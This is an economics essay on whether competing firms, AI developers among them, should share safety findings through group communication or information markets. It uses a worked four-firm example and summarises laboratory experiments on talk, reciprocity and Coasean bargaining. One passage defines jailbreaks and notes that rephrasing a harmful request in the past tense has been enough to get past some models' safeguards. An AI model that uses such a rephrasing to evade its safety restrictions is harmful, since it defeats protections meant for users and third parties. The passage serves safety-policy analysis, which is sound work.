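# Talk, Trade or Both: How Competing Firms Can Share Safety Information to Reduce a Harm They All Bear

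## Why rival firms withhold knowledge that would make them all safer

Firms in a hazardous industry compete, but they also depend on one another's care. When one has a bad accident, the others may face frightened customers, stricter rules and sometimes damage of their own, and the public suffers as well. Each firm also tends to know something that would make its rivals safer, such as a fault in a component that everybody uses, a better test, or a fix. Safety information is knowledge like this, which lowers the chance of an accident or the harm it causes. Much of it stays inside the firm that produced it, and people have long disagreed about how best to get it shared.

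One proposal is group communication, in which all the firms can talk to one another before or between their decisions, with no binding contract and no payment. Another is an information market, in which firms sell, license or swap safety information on agreed terms. Firms could also use both, or use neither and each decide alone what to give away. No published experiment is known to have tested all four arrangements with safety information held by rivals, so the case for each rests on theory, experiments with other goods and what hazardous industries have done.

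The harm at issue is an externality, which in economics means an effect on people outside a transaction that the firm causing it does not pay for. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people in the cars. A shared externality also falls on rival firms. This gives them a reason to care about one another's safety, but it also tempts them to free-ride, benefiting from the reduction in harm that others pay for while contributing nothing.

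Unlike most goods, safety information can be traded away and still kept. Only one buyer can use a given tonne of steel, but a test method works as well for the fourth firm as for the first, and an extra copy costs almost nothing to make. Once a finding exists, there is no technical reason for any firm that could use it to run the risk of going without it.

An information market differs from a permit market, in which firms trade a limited number of rights to impose the harm, as some polluters do. A firm that sells a permit must pollute less, and the total stays at whatever level the authority chose. When a firm sells a finding, harm falls with each copy that reaches a firm able to use it, and no authority sets the total. The two markets could support each other, since a firm short of permits would pay more for a finding that let it manage with fewer. But success in trading permits is only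 indirect evidence that firms would trade knowledge.

### Four firms and four limits

An example with invented numbers shows what each arrangement has to overcome. Four firms each hold one finding. Each firm has an 8% chance of an accident in a round, and each rival finding it receives cuts that chance by 2 percentage points. An accident at any firm does 50 units of harm to each of the four firms and 200 in total to outsiders. A firm that gives one finding to one rival loses an amount *d*, the disclosure cost, which represents its loss of competitive position. The example simply adds up expected harms.

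If firm A gives its finding to firm B, B's chance of an accident drops from 8% to 6%. Each of the four firms would lose 50 in that accident, so each is better off by 2% of 50, or 1. Outsiders would lose 200, so they are better off by 4. Whether the transfer is worth *d* depends on whose losses count.

| Whose losses count | Expected loss avoided by one transfer | Worth making if |
|---|---|---|
| The giver's | 1 | *d* is below 1 |
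| The giver's and the receiver's | 1 + 1 = 2 | *d* is below 2 |
| All four firms' | 4 × 1 = 4 | *d* is below 4 |
| The four firms' and the outsiders' | 4 + 4 = 8 | *d* is below 8 |

A firm gives a rival its finding unprompted only when *d* is below 1. If every firm gave its finding to every rival, the twelve transfers would lower each firm's accident chance to 2% and the total expected harm in a round from 128 to 32. When *d* is between 1 and 8, a transfer benefits society as a whole but not the firm that makes it.

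Once *d* exceeds 1, a firm gains more by free-riding than by sharing. If *d* is 3 and all four firms share everything, each avoids 12 in expected losses and pays 9, for a net gain of 3. If one firm instead uses the others' findings and shares none of its own, it avoids 9 and pays nothing, which triples its gain. The three that still share each avoid 9 and pay 9, so they gain nothing.

When *d* is between 1 and 2, A withholds the finding because it ignores what B would gain, and selling the finding solves this problem. If *d* is 1.5, sharing leaves A worse off by 0.5, even after counting its own improvement in safety, and B better off by 1, so any price between 0.5 and 1 benefits both. When *d* is above 2, no price works because A would need more than the finding is worth to B.

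When *d* is between 2 and 4, a deal between A and B alone leaves out the other two firms. Each of them gains 1 from a safer B but would rather let A and B arrange it. Only an agreement among all four can include those gains, and group communication is the natural way to reach one. If the agreement held, it would cover every *d* up to 4, including those between 1 and 2. But a promise to share may be only cheap talk, a message that is free to send, binds nobody and cannot be checked. In a single round, each firm saves *d* minus 1 on every finding it withholds, whatever the others do, so four self-interested firms facing a *d* of 3 would promise to share and then withhold their findings. Repeated dealings may change that incentive.

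Trade and talk each close at most one gap, judged by whose losses they newly bring into the decision. Trade adds the receiver's losses, and talk adds those of the other two firms. Together they could in principle reach 4, with talk bringing every firm into the negotiation and contracts enforcing what they agreed.

Even acting together, the four firms will not share a finding if *d*, the cost of a transfer, is above 4. With *d* at 5, a transfer costs the firms 5 and saves them 4, so all four would agree not to share, and outsiders would lose 4 each time. No deal among the firms can fix this, because the outsiders who would gain from sharing have no part in the deal. Someone else has to make the firms take the outsiders' losses into account. If a court made the firm that has the accident pay outsiders their 200, A's finding would be worth 5 to B instead of 1, and the limit for the four firms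 together would rise from 4 to 8.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes the same gap in a formal model of AI laboratories racing one another. Each laboratory counts only its own share of the danger that its speed adds. Gan also works out the single rule that would serve the laboratories best as a group, and notes that it falls short of a social optimum because it leaves out losses beyond the laboratories' own stakes. The model concerns speed rather than the exchange of findings, and Gan describes its numbers as illustrative, but the point about outside losses also applies to sharing findings.

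Some of the four-firm example's assumptions are open to question. It assumes that an accident at a rival harms a firm as much as one of its own, which is generous. If the damaged firm's customers move to its competitors, A gains nothing or even loses by making B safer, and will not share unprompted however small *d* is. The example also treats *d* as a pure loss, but B may gain some of the competitive position A loses. The pair then has more to bargain over, and a sale can succeed even when *d* is above 2. The example's choice to add up expected harms matters less. If only the first accident in a round did any damage, and accidents were independent, the chance of harm without sharing would be about 28% instead of the summed 32%.

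### Why people ask this about AI developers

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, brought AI into this discussion seven years ago. They argued that testing a system, studying its social effects, and delaying or dropping it when the results are bad all take time and money, and that losing time is most damaging where the first firm to market keeps an advantage. In most industries, customers, courts and regulators push firms to take these precautions anyway. They thought these pressures were weaker in AI because buyers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, developers and regulators measure safety poorly themselves, and much of the harm falls on third parties.

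When firms compete, one can improve its expected place in the race by cutting safety work to go faster. Its rivals fall behind, which gives them a reason to cut too. Once all of them have done so, each is roughly where it would have been anyway, but with a more dangerous system. The firms face a collective action problem because each believes it does better by cutting, even though every firm would have preferred that all keep up their safety work.

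Drug companies also race to market, but the same thing has not happened in their industry. According to Askell and colleagues, the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure hold established industries responsible for more of the harm they do, which keeps safety above a minimum level. They also concede that their argument holds only if being first brings at least a moderate advantage. Late entrants sometimes do better, partly because they can use the front-runner's research without paying for it.

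The paper's formal core is a game between two companies, each of which either cooperates or defects. A company cooperates when its expected payoff from doing so, given how likely it thinks the other is to cooperate, is higher than its payoff from defecting. Five things help:

- confidence that the other company will cooperate;
- a large gain when both do;
- a small loss for a company that cooperates alone;
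- a small gain for one that exploits the other's cooperation;
- a large loss when neither cooperates.

The last of these has a well-known precedent. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a plain-language summary of the paper, cites the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. After the accident, the industry set up and paid for a private body to evaluate plants and share the results.

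In this argument, cooperating means keeping up an acceptable level of investment in safety. Handing findings to a rival is different, so the argument does not apply to it unchanged. Suppose two of the four firms, with *d* at 1.5, can each cooperate by giving the other its finding. If both give, each gains 0.5. If only one gives, it loses 0.5 and the other gains 1. If neither gives, nothing changes. Whatever a firm believes about the other, it does better by 0.5 if it withholds. Confidence in the other firm, the first item on the list, therefore makes no difference in a single round of this game, which weakens the simplest case for talk, that it builds trust. Confidence starts to matter when today's conduct affects what others do tomorrow, or when something changes the payoffs so that giving is worthwhile provided the other firm gives too. Askell and colleagues note that repeated games are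 generally easier to solve than single ones, and that cooperation becomes more likely when the parties can redistribute the gains between them, which is roughly what a price does.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) repeats the warning about a race to the bottom and proposes joint safety research among the leading laboratories as one way to avoid it.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with guidance from more than 100 experts. They found that commercial considerations often make it difficult for AI developers to share information about how they build their systems and assess the risks. A developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious one. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is little evidence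 yet on how well these work over time. Information sharing among developers, the businesses that deploy their models and the companies that supply the infrastructure remains fragmented.

Two of their observations apply to the four-firm example. First, models that different companies built separately may share vulnerabilities, because the models seem to process information in similar ways. This makes it plausible that one firm's finding would reduce another's risk. Second, legal liability for harm from AI remains unclear. For now, AI developers cannot count on the courts to make the outsiders' 200 a cost to the firm that has the accident.

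### What counts as pre-competitive

Advocates of sharing often call safety knowledge pre-competitive, meaning that rivals can share it without giving up what they compete on. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of an international conference of AI scientists, describes similar "areas of mutual interest", where developers would find it in their own interest to share results widely, much as Boeing and Airbus collaborate on aviation safety while competing to sell aircraft. In the example, calling knowledge pre-competitive amounts to claiming that *d* is below 1. Where that is true, firms can share the knowledge directly, without a forum or a market. The label is less useful where *d* is in dispute, and three kinds of safety information show how easily such disputes arise.

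Competition can discourage firms from sharing even incident reports, which describe failures rather than anything they sell. *My Precious Crash Data* (Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with twelve people at twelve organisations who work with records of self-driving car crashes and near-crashes. All of them saw the benefits of sharing, and some thought it absurd that so many companies were sending test cars down the same streets to collect the same data. Yet they were mostly unwilling to make their own records public, because the records are expensive to curate and reveal how a company's models and infrastructure work. They also regarded safety knowledge as a private asset that gives their employers an edge. The interviewees were recruited through the researchers' own contacts in 2023 and were staff rather than the executives who would decide, so their views cannot be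 taken to represent the industry. Still, their accounts imply a *d* well above 1.

A company's willingness to share a safety report depends heavily on how much detail it contains. The reports that companies must file on self-driving tests are often limited to details such as the month of a crash, the manufacturer and whether anyone was hurt. Disclosing these does a company little harm and teaches a rival's engineers almost nothing. A full sensor record might well be worth 2 percentage points to them, but the company wants to keep that to itself. Which details are useful also depends on the reader. A regulator may need to know how often failures happen and who was responsible, while a rival needs the cause and the fix. For similar reasons, Frontier Model Forum (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, treats information sharing and incident reporting as distinct tools, and warns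 that a mechanism that conflates them may be too broad to act on or too narrow for oversight.

Firms do sometimes give away things that are worth money. Sandhaus and colleagues recall that Volvo let other manufacturers use its patented safety belt freely, which reportedly saved millions of lives. The four-firm example excludes such decisions because its firms care only about their own losses. Askell and colleagues make the same assumption for much of their argument, but they say that they do so to study a worst case and that they don't believe it is true of real companies.

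A jailbreak is an input that gets a model past its safety restrictions. News of an attack reveals little about a product, and the same attack may well work on a rival's model. Some attacks are very simple. Bengio and colleagues mention that putting a harmful request into the past tense has been enough. "Pre-competitive" seems about right for attacks, and *FMF Information-Sharing*, which describes what the Frontier Model Forum's members agreed in 2025 to exchange, lists jailbreaks among the vulnerabilities covered. Defences are harder to classify. Business customers will pay for a filter that stops attacks without annoying legitimate users, and its code may be hard to separate from the rest of the product. Sharing a defence also carries a risk that *d* leaves out. If the details reach attackers, every firm that relies on the filter becomes less safe, and so do outsiders. A defence might be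 fit to share among four rivals under some confidentiality but unfit to publish, and no single value of *d* can express that difference.

The label fails altogether when an alignment technique, a method of getting a model to do what its developers intend, also makes the model more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers, and training then favours the kind they prefer. It began as alignment research and became part of what made chatbots worth paying for. A firm that shares such a technique gives its rival a better product, so *d* is large. The rival gains most of what the sharer loses, so a licence at the right price could suit both firms even with *d* far above 2. The two firms outside that deal would then face a stronger competitor, and they might well want to stop it. And if the technique lets B release a more capable model sooner,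 B's chance of an accident may fall by less than 2 points, or not at all.

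## The case for group communication

In the four-firm example, sharing a finding with a *d* between 2 and 4 is worthwhile for the group, but no two firms can agree on a price for it. The simplest way to bring the other two firms into the decision is to let all four talk.

Talk also has practical advantages. A forum costs little to set up, and one meeting reaches every firm, whereas dealing in pairs takes six negotiations for four firms and forty-five for ten. Firms can share a finding without first putting a price on it. Engineers can explain what they found, including why a test failed and whether a rival's equipment is likely to have the same fault. Firms that meet regularly can also make promises to one another and reproach a member that lets the others down. Sceptics doubt that any of this changes what a firm does after the meeting.

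### Promises in a single round

When the four firms meet only once, each does better by withholding, whatever it has promised and whatever the others do. With *d* at 2.5, withholding saves a firm 1.5 per rival, or 4.5 in all. A firm that meant to withhold would promise to share just as readily as one that meant to share, so the others learn nothing from the promise, and by this reasoning talk should make no difference.

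People behave differently in laboratory experiments. Mark Isaac and James Walker showed in 1988 that groups put more into a common fund when members could discuss it first, even though each member did best individually by putting in nothing. In 1992 Elinor Ostrom, Walker and Roy Gardner tested a shared resource that each user was tempted to overuse. Groups that could talk repeatedly overused it much less, and mostly kept to agreements that nobody could enforce. The agreements held up less well when the experimenters gave people more to invest, and so more to gain by cheating. In some groups, members could pay to fine one another. Without talk, the fines cancelled much of the gain from reducing overuse, but groups that talked and chose their own system of fines came close to the best possible result.

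Daniel Balliet's 2010 meta-analysis of experiments on talk and cooperation found that talk had a large positive effect on cooperation. The effect was stronger face to face than in writing, and stronger in larger groups than in smaller ones. Supporters of group communication can reasonably cite these results, though public funds and shared resources differ from safety findings because giving money to a common fund doesn't give a competitor something it can use to compete.

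Several things could explain why talk works when the simple theory predicts it won't. Many people dislike breaking a promise. In the example, anyone who would give up 1.5 per rival to avoid breaking one would share. Talk also changes what people expect of one another, which matters to those who will cooperate as long as others do. And a discussion can produce a plan, so each member knows what counts as doing its part. The first explanation is probably the weakest for firms, because the engineer who made the promise may not decide what information the firm shares, and the board may feel no discomfort about breaking a promise someone else made.

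Gächter, von Krogh and Haefliger (2006), in *Private-Collective Innovation and the Fragility of Knowledge Sharing*, measured how willing 228 students in Switzerland were to share knowledge without talking first. A leader chose whether to share some knowledge, and then a follower chose whether to share too. Each player started with 10 points and gained 20 if the other shared. In some versions, a player who took the other's knowledge and concealed their own also received a bonus of 10, 20 or 30 points. Every student played sixteen versions without discussing them or learning the results. The instructions called the options "left" and "right" to avoid hinting at which one students ought to choose.

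When followers got no bonus for concealing, about 73% of them shared after the leader had shared. With a bonus of 10, which meant 40 points instead of 30, only 20% to 29% did, and with a bonus of 30, only 10% to 14% did. Leaders seem to have expected this, because they shared less often when the follower stood to gain from concealing. The chance that both would share fell by 45.9 percentage points when the follower's bonus rose from 0 to 10.

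Some goodwill survived, since a purely self-interested follower would never have turned down the bonus. But cooperation collapsed at the first and smallest one offered. In the four-firm example, goodwill mainly helps firms share knowledge that really is pre-competitive, and a forum needs something more to get them past a *d* of 2.5. The experiment does not show whether talking beforehand would have made the drop smaller.

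### When the same firms meet again

Repeated dealings give even a self-interested firm a reason to keep its promise. If all four firms share at a *d* of 2.5, each gains 4.5 a round. A firm that withholds its own findings while the others still share gains 9 in that round, but gains nothing afterwards if the others respond by stopping for good.

The choice then depends on how much the firm cares about the future. Let *w* be the weight it gives to the next round relative to this one, so at 0.8, a gain next round counts for 80% of the same gain today. Sharing in every round is worth 4.5 + 4.5*w* + 4.5*w*² + ... = 4.5/(1 − *w*), and withholding is worth 9. Sharing is therefore at least as good when *w* is 0.5 or more. For any *d* between 1 and 4, the same steps give a minimum weight of (*d* − 1)/3, which is one sixth when *d* is 1.5 and five sixths when *d* is 3.5.

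Never sharing is also a stable outcome, because no firm gains by sharing alone when it expects the others to withhold. When the game repeats, the firms may therefore be stuck in the worse of two stable outcomes, and talk could help them get out even if each cares only about its own profit. If they can agree to start sharing, and agree on what will happen to a firm that stops, each may find it worthwhile to go along.

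The weight *w* reflects both a firm's impatience and the chance that there will be a next round worth having. A firm that expects one product launch to settle the market has little reason to protect an arrangement whose benefits come later. If all the firms know which round will be the last, they have no reason to share in it, which removes the reason to share in the round before, and so on back to the first. Sharing can also fail when the stakes rise. Suppose *w* is exactly 0.5 and A would lose 3 per rival by sharing its current finding, but 2.5 per rival by sharing later ones, as before. A withholds the finding, because doing so saves it 6 now and loses it future gains worth 4.5.

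All this assumes that the others notice at once when A withholds a finding. But when A sends nothing, they can't see whether it had anything to send. If they take several rounds to find out, A gains 9 in each of them, and sharing holds only if the round in which they find out counts at least half as much as today's. If it takes four rounds, the minimum weight on the next round rises from 0.5 to about 0.84. A forum whose members visit one another's sites or compare notes on common suppliers might shorten the delay, but talk alone can't reveal a finding that nobody outside the firm suspects.

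The shared harm makes it hard to punish a firm that withholds information. Suppose A withholds and the other three exclude it but go on sharing among themselves. Their six transfers make them safer, which saves A 6 a round even though it shares nothing. As a member in good standing, A gained only 4.5. To make A worse off, the other three would have to stop sharing with one another as well, and each would lose a gain of 1 a round. Firms that communicate well may well agree to keep sharing instead. Exclusion works as a punishment only when *d* is below 2, because membership is then worth more than 6. Above that, the group may need a penalty that goes beyond communication, such as the fines that Ostrom and her colleagues studied.

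In the example, the full threat sustains sharing more easily in a larger group, although people often say that such arrangements break down as groups grow. With a fifth firm and a fifth finding, the minimum weight at a *d* of 2.5 falls from 0.5 to 0.375, because each firm has more to lose if everyone stops. Balliet's result on larger groups is consistent with this, though it may have other causes. But the example assumes that the fifth finding is as useful as the first four and that withholding is as easy to spot among five firms as among four, and both assumptions become harder to defend as more firms join.

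### Silence, false reports and vagueness

Firms in a forum can withhold information or share false information. Berg, Chen and Kantarcioglu (2013), in *The dynamics of costly information sharing, falsification and accuracy*, ran an experiment in which people could do either. They put 100 people into pairs, gave each member part of a small database, and asked each pair to reconstruct the whole. Sending an entry to the other member cost $1, and the sender filled in the entry and could falsify it. In the cooperative version, both members earned $12 if either got the whole database right. In the tournament version, the first to get it right earned $24 and the other earned nothing. Pairs stayed together for 16 rounds at a time.

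Rivalry reduced sharing but didn't end it. People who held two entries passed on an average of 1.616 when they shared the reward and 1.284 when they competed for it. The second figure is well above the zero that theory predicts for competitors who meet only once. Repetition may explain part of the difference, because participants based their decisions heavily on what the other person had done in recent rounds, as they would under an unspoken agreement. The average among competitors fell to 1.140 when the researchers gave each of them four entries instead of two, with a good deal of overlap between their sets.

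False entries were fairly rare, but far more common in the tournament than in the cooperative version. They are hard to explain as a calculated strategy, because a player who wanted to withhold information from a rival could send nothing and save the dollar. In the cooperative version with two entries each, an average contribution in one round led the partner to share more in the next, but a false entry cancelled that increase. This supports the claim that people who deal with each other repeatedly can enforce honesty, at least where they can soon tell a false report from a true one.

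Economic theory gives less reason for optimism about messages that are free to send. Lafky and Wilson, in *Experimenting with Incentives for Information Transmission*, cite the standard result that full honesty is impossible when the sender and listener want different things, and that less information can get through the further their interests diverge. In experiments, they note, people tell the truth more often than this predicts, and listeners believe them more than they should. In their own experiment on product recommendations, senders stayed fairly honest under moderate conflicts of interest, but the least information got through when the sender earned money only if the listener chose one particular product. When listeners didn't know about such a payment, it misled them in the short run and damaged future trust.

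A firm that describes its safety work to rivals wants them to avoid accidents, but it also wants to beat them. Lying is risky when a rival can try the test or fix and see whether it works, so vagueness is safer. A firm can truthfully say that it has "strengthened its monitoring" and leave out the one setting that made the difference. Participants in Berg and colleagues' experiment could not be vague because every entry was exact, so we can learn little about vagueness from their results.

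### Why a rival might want to reply

The repeated game relies on the threat of losing future help. *Conversations among Competitors* (Stein, 2008) offers a different reason for rivals to speak honestly, one that doesn't require a shared harm or an agreed punishment. In Stein's model, a player can have a new insight only by building on the other player's latest thought. A player who withholds an idea gains a temporary lead but ends the conversation, and so loses any chance of the next idea.

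Two firms take turns, and the firm whose turn it is comes up with a new idea with probability *p*. Each idea a firm holds multiplies its production cost by β, a number below 1, so *n* ideas bring the cost down to βⁿ. In part of the market each firm has its own customers, where any fall in cost is profit. In the remaining fraction θ, the two compete on price, and only the firm with more ideas earns anything.

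Suppose a firm has just had the idea that brings its total to *t*, while its rival has *t* − 1. If the firm conceals the idea, the conversation ends and it earns an extra θβᵗ⁻¹(1 − β) from the contested customers. If it shares, it gives up that gain but may receive a reply that it can build on. As long as both firms keep sharing whenever they can, future ideas are worth (1 − θ)βᵗ(1 − β)*p*/(1 − *p*β) to the firm. Comparing the two amounts shows that the firm should share if *p*β is at least θ.

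The rule for when sharing is worthwhile doesn't depend on how many ideas the firms have already exchanged, so a conversation between equals that was worth starting is worth continuing. Sharing is more likely to last when replies are likely, when later ideas are still valuable, and when the firms compete for only a small part of the market. But a firm that expects silence in return has no reason to share, even if the rule is satisfied. As in the repeated game, either sharing or silence can persist, depending on what the firms believe about each other.

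Stein's reasoning applies best to unfinished knowledge. An engineer who can only partly explain a failure may need a rival's observation to complete the explanation, and can expect to get something back by sharing the part already worked out, whereas a firm with a tested fix doesn't need a reply. Every finding in the four-firm example is complete and useful by itself, so the example leaves out this motive and may understate how much conversation can help early in an investigation.

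*Expectations of Reciprocity when Competitors Share Information* (Ganglmair, Holcomb and Myung, 2019) tested the model on 100 students at the University of Texas at Dallas. The students played fund managers who could exchange investment ideas while competing for the same investors' money. The first player always began with an idea. After that, each player had either a 90% or a 50% chance of getting a new idea on their turn. The four combinations of these chances made four versions of the experiment, and each student took part in only one.

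| First player's chance of a later idea | Second player's chance | First players' opening decisions to share |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 89.4% |
| 50% | 90% | 81.1% |
| 90% | 50% | 62.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 59.3% |

First players cared most about whether the rival would be willing to share, then about whether the rival would have an idea to send back, and less about their own chance of having one. Before each decision, players estimated how likely the rival was to share. A first player was about 5.6 percentage points more likely to share when that estimate was 10 points higher, and about 3.5 points more likely when the rival's chance of having an idea was 10 points higher.

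First players were about 8 percentage points less likely to open by sharing with a new partner if a rival in an earlier match had concealed an idea. Those who had concealed an idea themselves were about 26 points less likely to, perhaps because they were already reluctant to share or because they assumed that others would conceal ideas too.

This supports group communication only indirectly. If beliefs about a rival's intentions drive sharing, and talk improves those beliefs, then talk should increase sharing. The experiment did not test whether talk improves beliefs, because the players were anonymous and could not communicate. It is also uncertain whether beliefs drive sharing, since the experiment recorded beliefs without changing them, and trusting people may be more inclined to share anyway.

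### When one firm knows much more than the others

Real competitors rarely start out equal. *When Goliath Shares with David* (Ganglmair and Holcomb, 2026) examines what happens when one side begins with more ideas. The data come from the same series of sessions as the earlier paper and cover 118 students, 24 of whom were also in that paper. All players had a 90% chance of a new idea, with β at 3/4 and θ at 3/8.

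If one player starts with more information, only the opening decision changes. That player must share all its information to begin the exchange, and it keeps its full lead if it refuses. The payoffs below follow from Ganglmair and Holcomb's formulas, on a scale where 1 is the most a firm could earn. They assume that the second player starts with no information and, in the figures for sharing, that both players continue to share.

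| Ideas the first player starts with | Payoff from concealing them | Expected payoff from sharing them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

Players should therefore share when they lead by two ideas but not when they lead by three. The experimental results broadly matched this prediction. Among first players with two ideas, 79.3% shared with a rival who had none and 79.6% with a rival who had one. Among those with three, 94.7% shared with a rival who had two, but only 64.4% with a rival who had none. Under the model, that last figure should be zero, so people were again more generous than self-interest predicts. Most of the reluctance came from people who were unwilling to share in general, only 37% of whom shared first when their rival was three ideas behind. The statistical evidence is somewhat weaker than the size of the drop suggests, because each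 treatment had only two separate groups of players.

Once the better-informed player had shared first, the size of the original gap no longer mattered. At least 90% of the first players who got another turn shared in the third round, whatever the starting positions. Ganglmair and Holcomb conclude that unequal partners mostly need help with the first step, and suggest pilot projects or disclosure in stages so that the better-informed partner risks less at a time. They also think a wide gap will take a lot of communication to overcome. They tested none of these remedies, but a standing forum would be a natural place to try them, since a member can begin with a minor finding and see what others share in return.

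This approach may have a limit. Stein also models a chain of conversations in which A talks to B, B talks to C, and so on. Rough ideas can travel far down the chain, but valuable ones tend to stay within a small group, because a firm that has developed many insights with one partner gives up a bigger lead each time it talks to someone new. A forum of ten firms might therefore pass early warnings to all its members while only two or three share the best-developed fixes.

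## The case for a market

The firm with the best fix often has the least to learn from a forum, even though it has the most to share. Supporters of an information market propose that such a firm be paid. A price can cover its disclosure cost, so even a firm that cares only about profit will accept it. A market also gives firms a reason to look for the findings that would help others most, because more useful findings can sell for more.

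### What a price can do

As the four-firm example showed, when *d* is 1.5, any price between 0.5 and 1 benefits both A and B. If A sells its finding to B for 0.75, each gains 0.25, while C and D each gain 1 and pay nothing.

If all twelve sales go through at 0.75, each firm sells three findings and buys three, so its payments cancel out. It avoids 12 in expected losses and bears 4.5 in disclosure costs, for a net gain of 7.5. A firm that refused to trade would still benefit from the six sales among the others, but it would gain only 6, losing 0.25 on every deal it turned down. If the firms had instead promised to share without payment, at the same *d*, each would save 0.5 on every finding it withheld. The market can therefore work in a single round, between firms that don't trust one another and never expect to meet again, provided a court will enforce the contract.

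In the Swiss experiment by Gächter and colleagues, sharing collapsed once students could earn 10 points by concealing what they knew. A payment of more than 10 points for sharing would have outweighed that gain, but the experiment did not include one.

Prices also affect what firms choose to investigate. At a *d* of 1.5, a firm that sells a finding to three rivals for almost 1 each ends up nearly 1.5 ahead, which it can put towards the cost of the research. If it gave the finding to all three, it would end up 1.5 behind. A finding that cut a buyer's risk by 3 percentage points instead of 2 would be worth 1.5 to the buyer instead of 1. Even so, firms will do less safety research than would be best for everyone, because a buyer will pay no more than 1 for a transfer that avoids 8 in losses across the four firms and outsiders.

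### Coase's argument

Ronald Coase made the classic case for bargaining over an externality in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). In one of his examples, a rancher's cattle stray onto a neighbouring farmer's land and eat the crops. If the law makes the rancher pay for the damage, he will keep an extra animal only when it earns him more than it destroys. If the law lets the cattle roam, the farmer will pay him to keep fewer whenever an animal destroys more than it earns. The herd ends up the same size under either law, and only the payments differ.

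Economists later turned this into the Coase theorem, though Medema (2015) points out that they disagree about what the theorem is, and that some defend versions others consider false. *Bargaining in the Absence of Property Rights* (Bar-Gill and Engel, 2015) lists four conditions for it: perfect property rights, perfectly enforced contracts, common knowledge of what each side values, and no cost to bargaining. *Experimental Tests of the Coase Theorem with Large Bargaining Groups* (Hoffman and Spitzer, 1986) identifies several more in Coase's original reasoning, including that only two parties bargain and that courts cost nothing to use. Coase called costless bargaining a very unrealistic assumption, and much of his article examines what happens without it.

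For safety information, the relevant right is the right to keep a finding secret. When *d* is 1.5, B will buy A's finding if the law allows secrecy. If the law instead entitled B to the finding but let B waive that right for a fee, A would pay at most 0.5 for the waiver and B would want at least 1, so B would keep the right. B gets the finding in both cases, as Coase's argument predicts.

### How well people bargain

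Experiments mostly support the theorem in simple settings. In 1982 Hoffman and Spitzer had pairs of students choose between sums of money. In one version, a coin toss gave one student the right to take $12 and leave the other with nothing, but the pair could have $14 if they agreed on how to divide it. Pairs nearly always chose the $14 and typically split it equally, so the student with the right to $12 accepted $7. The pairs reached the efficient outcome, but fairness influenced how they split the money more than bargaining power did.

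Bar-Gill and Engel count this experiment and the 1986 one on larger groups among the majority that found bargaining efficient. They also cite a review of 2,052 bargaining pairs in which 31% of pairs reached an inefficient outcome. Some of the experiments in that review made bargaining costly by design.

The law often gives the owner of a safety finding little protection. A company may be free to copy a rival's test once it knows how the test works. Bar-Gill and Engel's experiment is relevant because it tested whether people can bargain efficiently with contracts alone. Each pair of students received a token worth 30 units to one of them and nothing to the other. The student with no use for the token named a price, which the other could only accept or reject. In the standard version, the student naming the price owned the token. In a second version, the student who valued the token held it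 but could lose it unless they reached a deal. In a third, the token was destroyed if they didn't agree.

The lack of ownership made no detectable difference. Buyers accepted 28 of 36 offers in each of the first two versions. In the third, they accepted 28 of the 33 offers that would have left the token with the student who valued it. Average demands were between 19 and 21 units, although in theory the student naming the price could have asked for nearly 30. With only 36 pairs in each version, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Each bargain also involved just two people, and Bar-Gill and Engel note that in a larger society, somebody who relies on contracts alone needs one with everyone who might take the good.

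### When the buyer doesn't know what the seller needs

The students in that experiment knew what the token was worth to each of them, but a firm will rarely know a rival's *d*. Suppose B thinks A's *d* is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.7. If it is 0.5, A will share without payment. If it is 1.7, A needs at least 0.7. If B offers 0.7, it is certain to get the finding, for a net gain of 0.3. If B offers nothing, it gets the finding half the time, for an expected gain of 0.5. B therefore offers nothing, even if A says its *d* is high, because A would say the same if it were low. When *d* really is 1.7, a sale that would have benefited both firms doesn't happen.

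Nieken and Schmitz studied this problem in *Contracting under Asymmetric Information and Externalities* (2023), with 320 students in Karlsruhe. Player A could carry out a project that benefited player B by a known amount, either 14 or 24. The project either earned A 6 or cost A 10, with equal probability, and only A knew which. Even when it cost A 10, the project left the pair better off overall. In half the sessions, B made a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. In the others, the two had three minutes to chat and exchange binding offers. If they failed to agree, A could still carry out the project unpaid. The students played eight rounds, each with a new partner.

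When the project earned A 6, it went ahead at least 94% of the time in every version. The table shows how often it went ahead when it cost A 10.

| B's benefit | Single offer: result | Single offer: theory | Free bargaining: result | Free bargaining: theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 9% | 0% | 56% | At most 50% |
| 24 | 51% | 100% | 69% | At most 100% |

If the benefit is 14, B does better to offer nothing, which leaves an average of 7, than to pay 10, which leaves a certain 4. If the benefit is 24, B should pay, because paying leaves 14 and offering nothing leaves an average of only 12. A finding of modest value is therefore harder to trade than one of great value, even when both are worth sharing. The 50% limit is more troubling for the market's supporters, because it applies to every voluntary bargaining procedure that self-interested players could use.

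Free bargaining did better than a single offer, but it still failed in almost a third of the cases where B stood to gain 24 and complete success was theoretically possible. The success rate rose with practice, reaching 81% in the last four rounds. An agreement was more likely when A said outright that the project would lose money and talked about honesty and trust, and less likely when A talked about fairness. The experiment can't show how much of the improvement over a single offer came from talking, because free bargaining also let both players make and revise offers.

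### When most of the gain falls outside the deal

When *d* is 2.5, A would need at least 1.5 for its finding and B would pay at most 1, so no pair gains from a sale. Giving B a right to the finding doesn't help if B can waive it. A would pay up to 1.5 for the waiver and B would accept anything above 1, so they would agree to keep the finding secret, and C and D would lose 1 each. Coase's argument still holds for the pair, but it no longer leads to the best result for all four firms.

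A contract among several firms could include those gains. Suppose some of the firms form a pool whose members share all their findings with one another but not with outsiders.

| Firms in the pool | Net gain to each member | Gain to each firm outside |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 4.5 | – |

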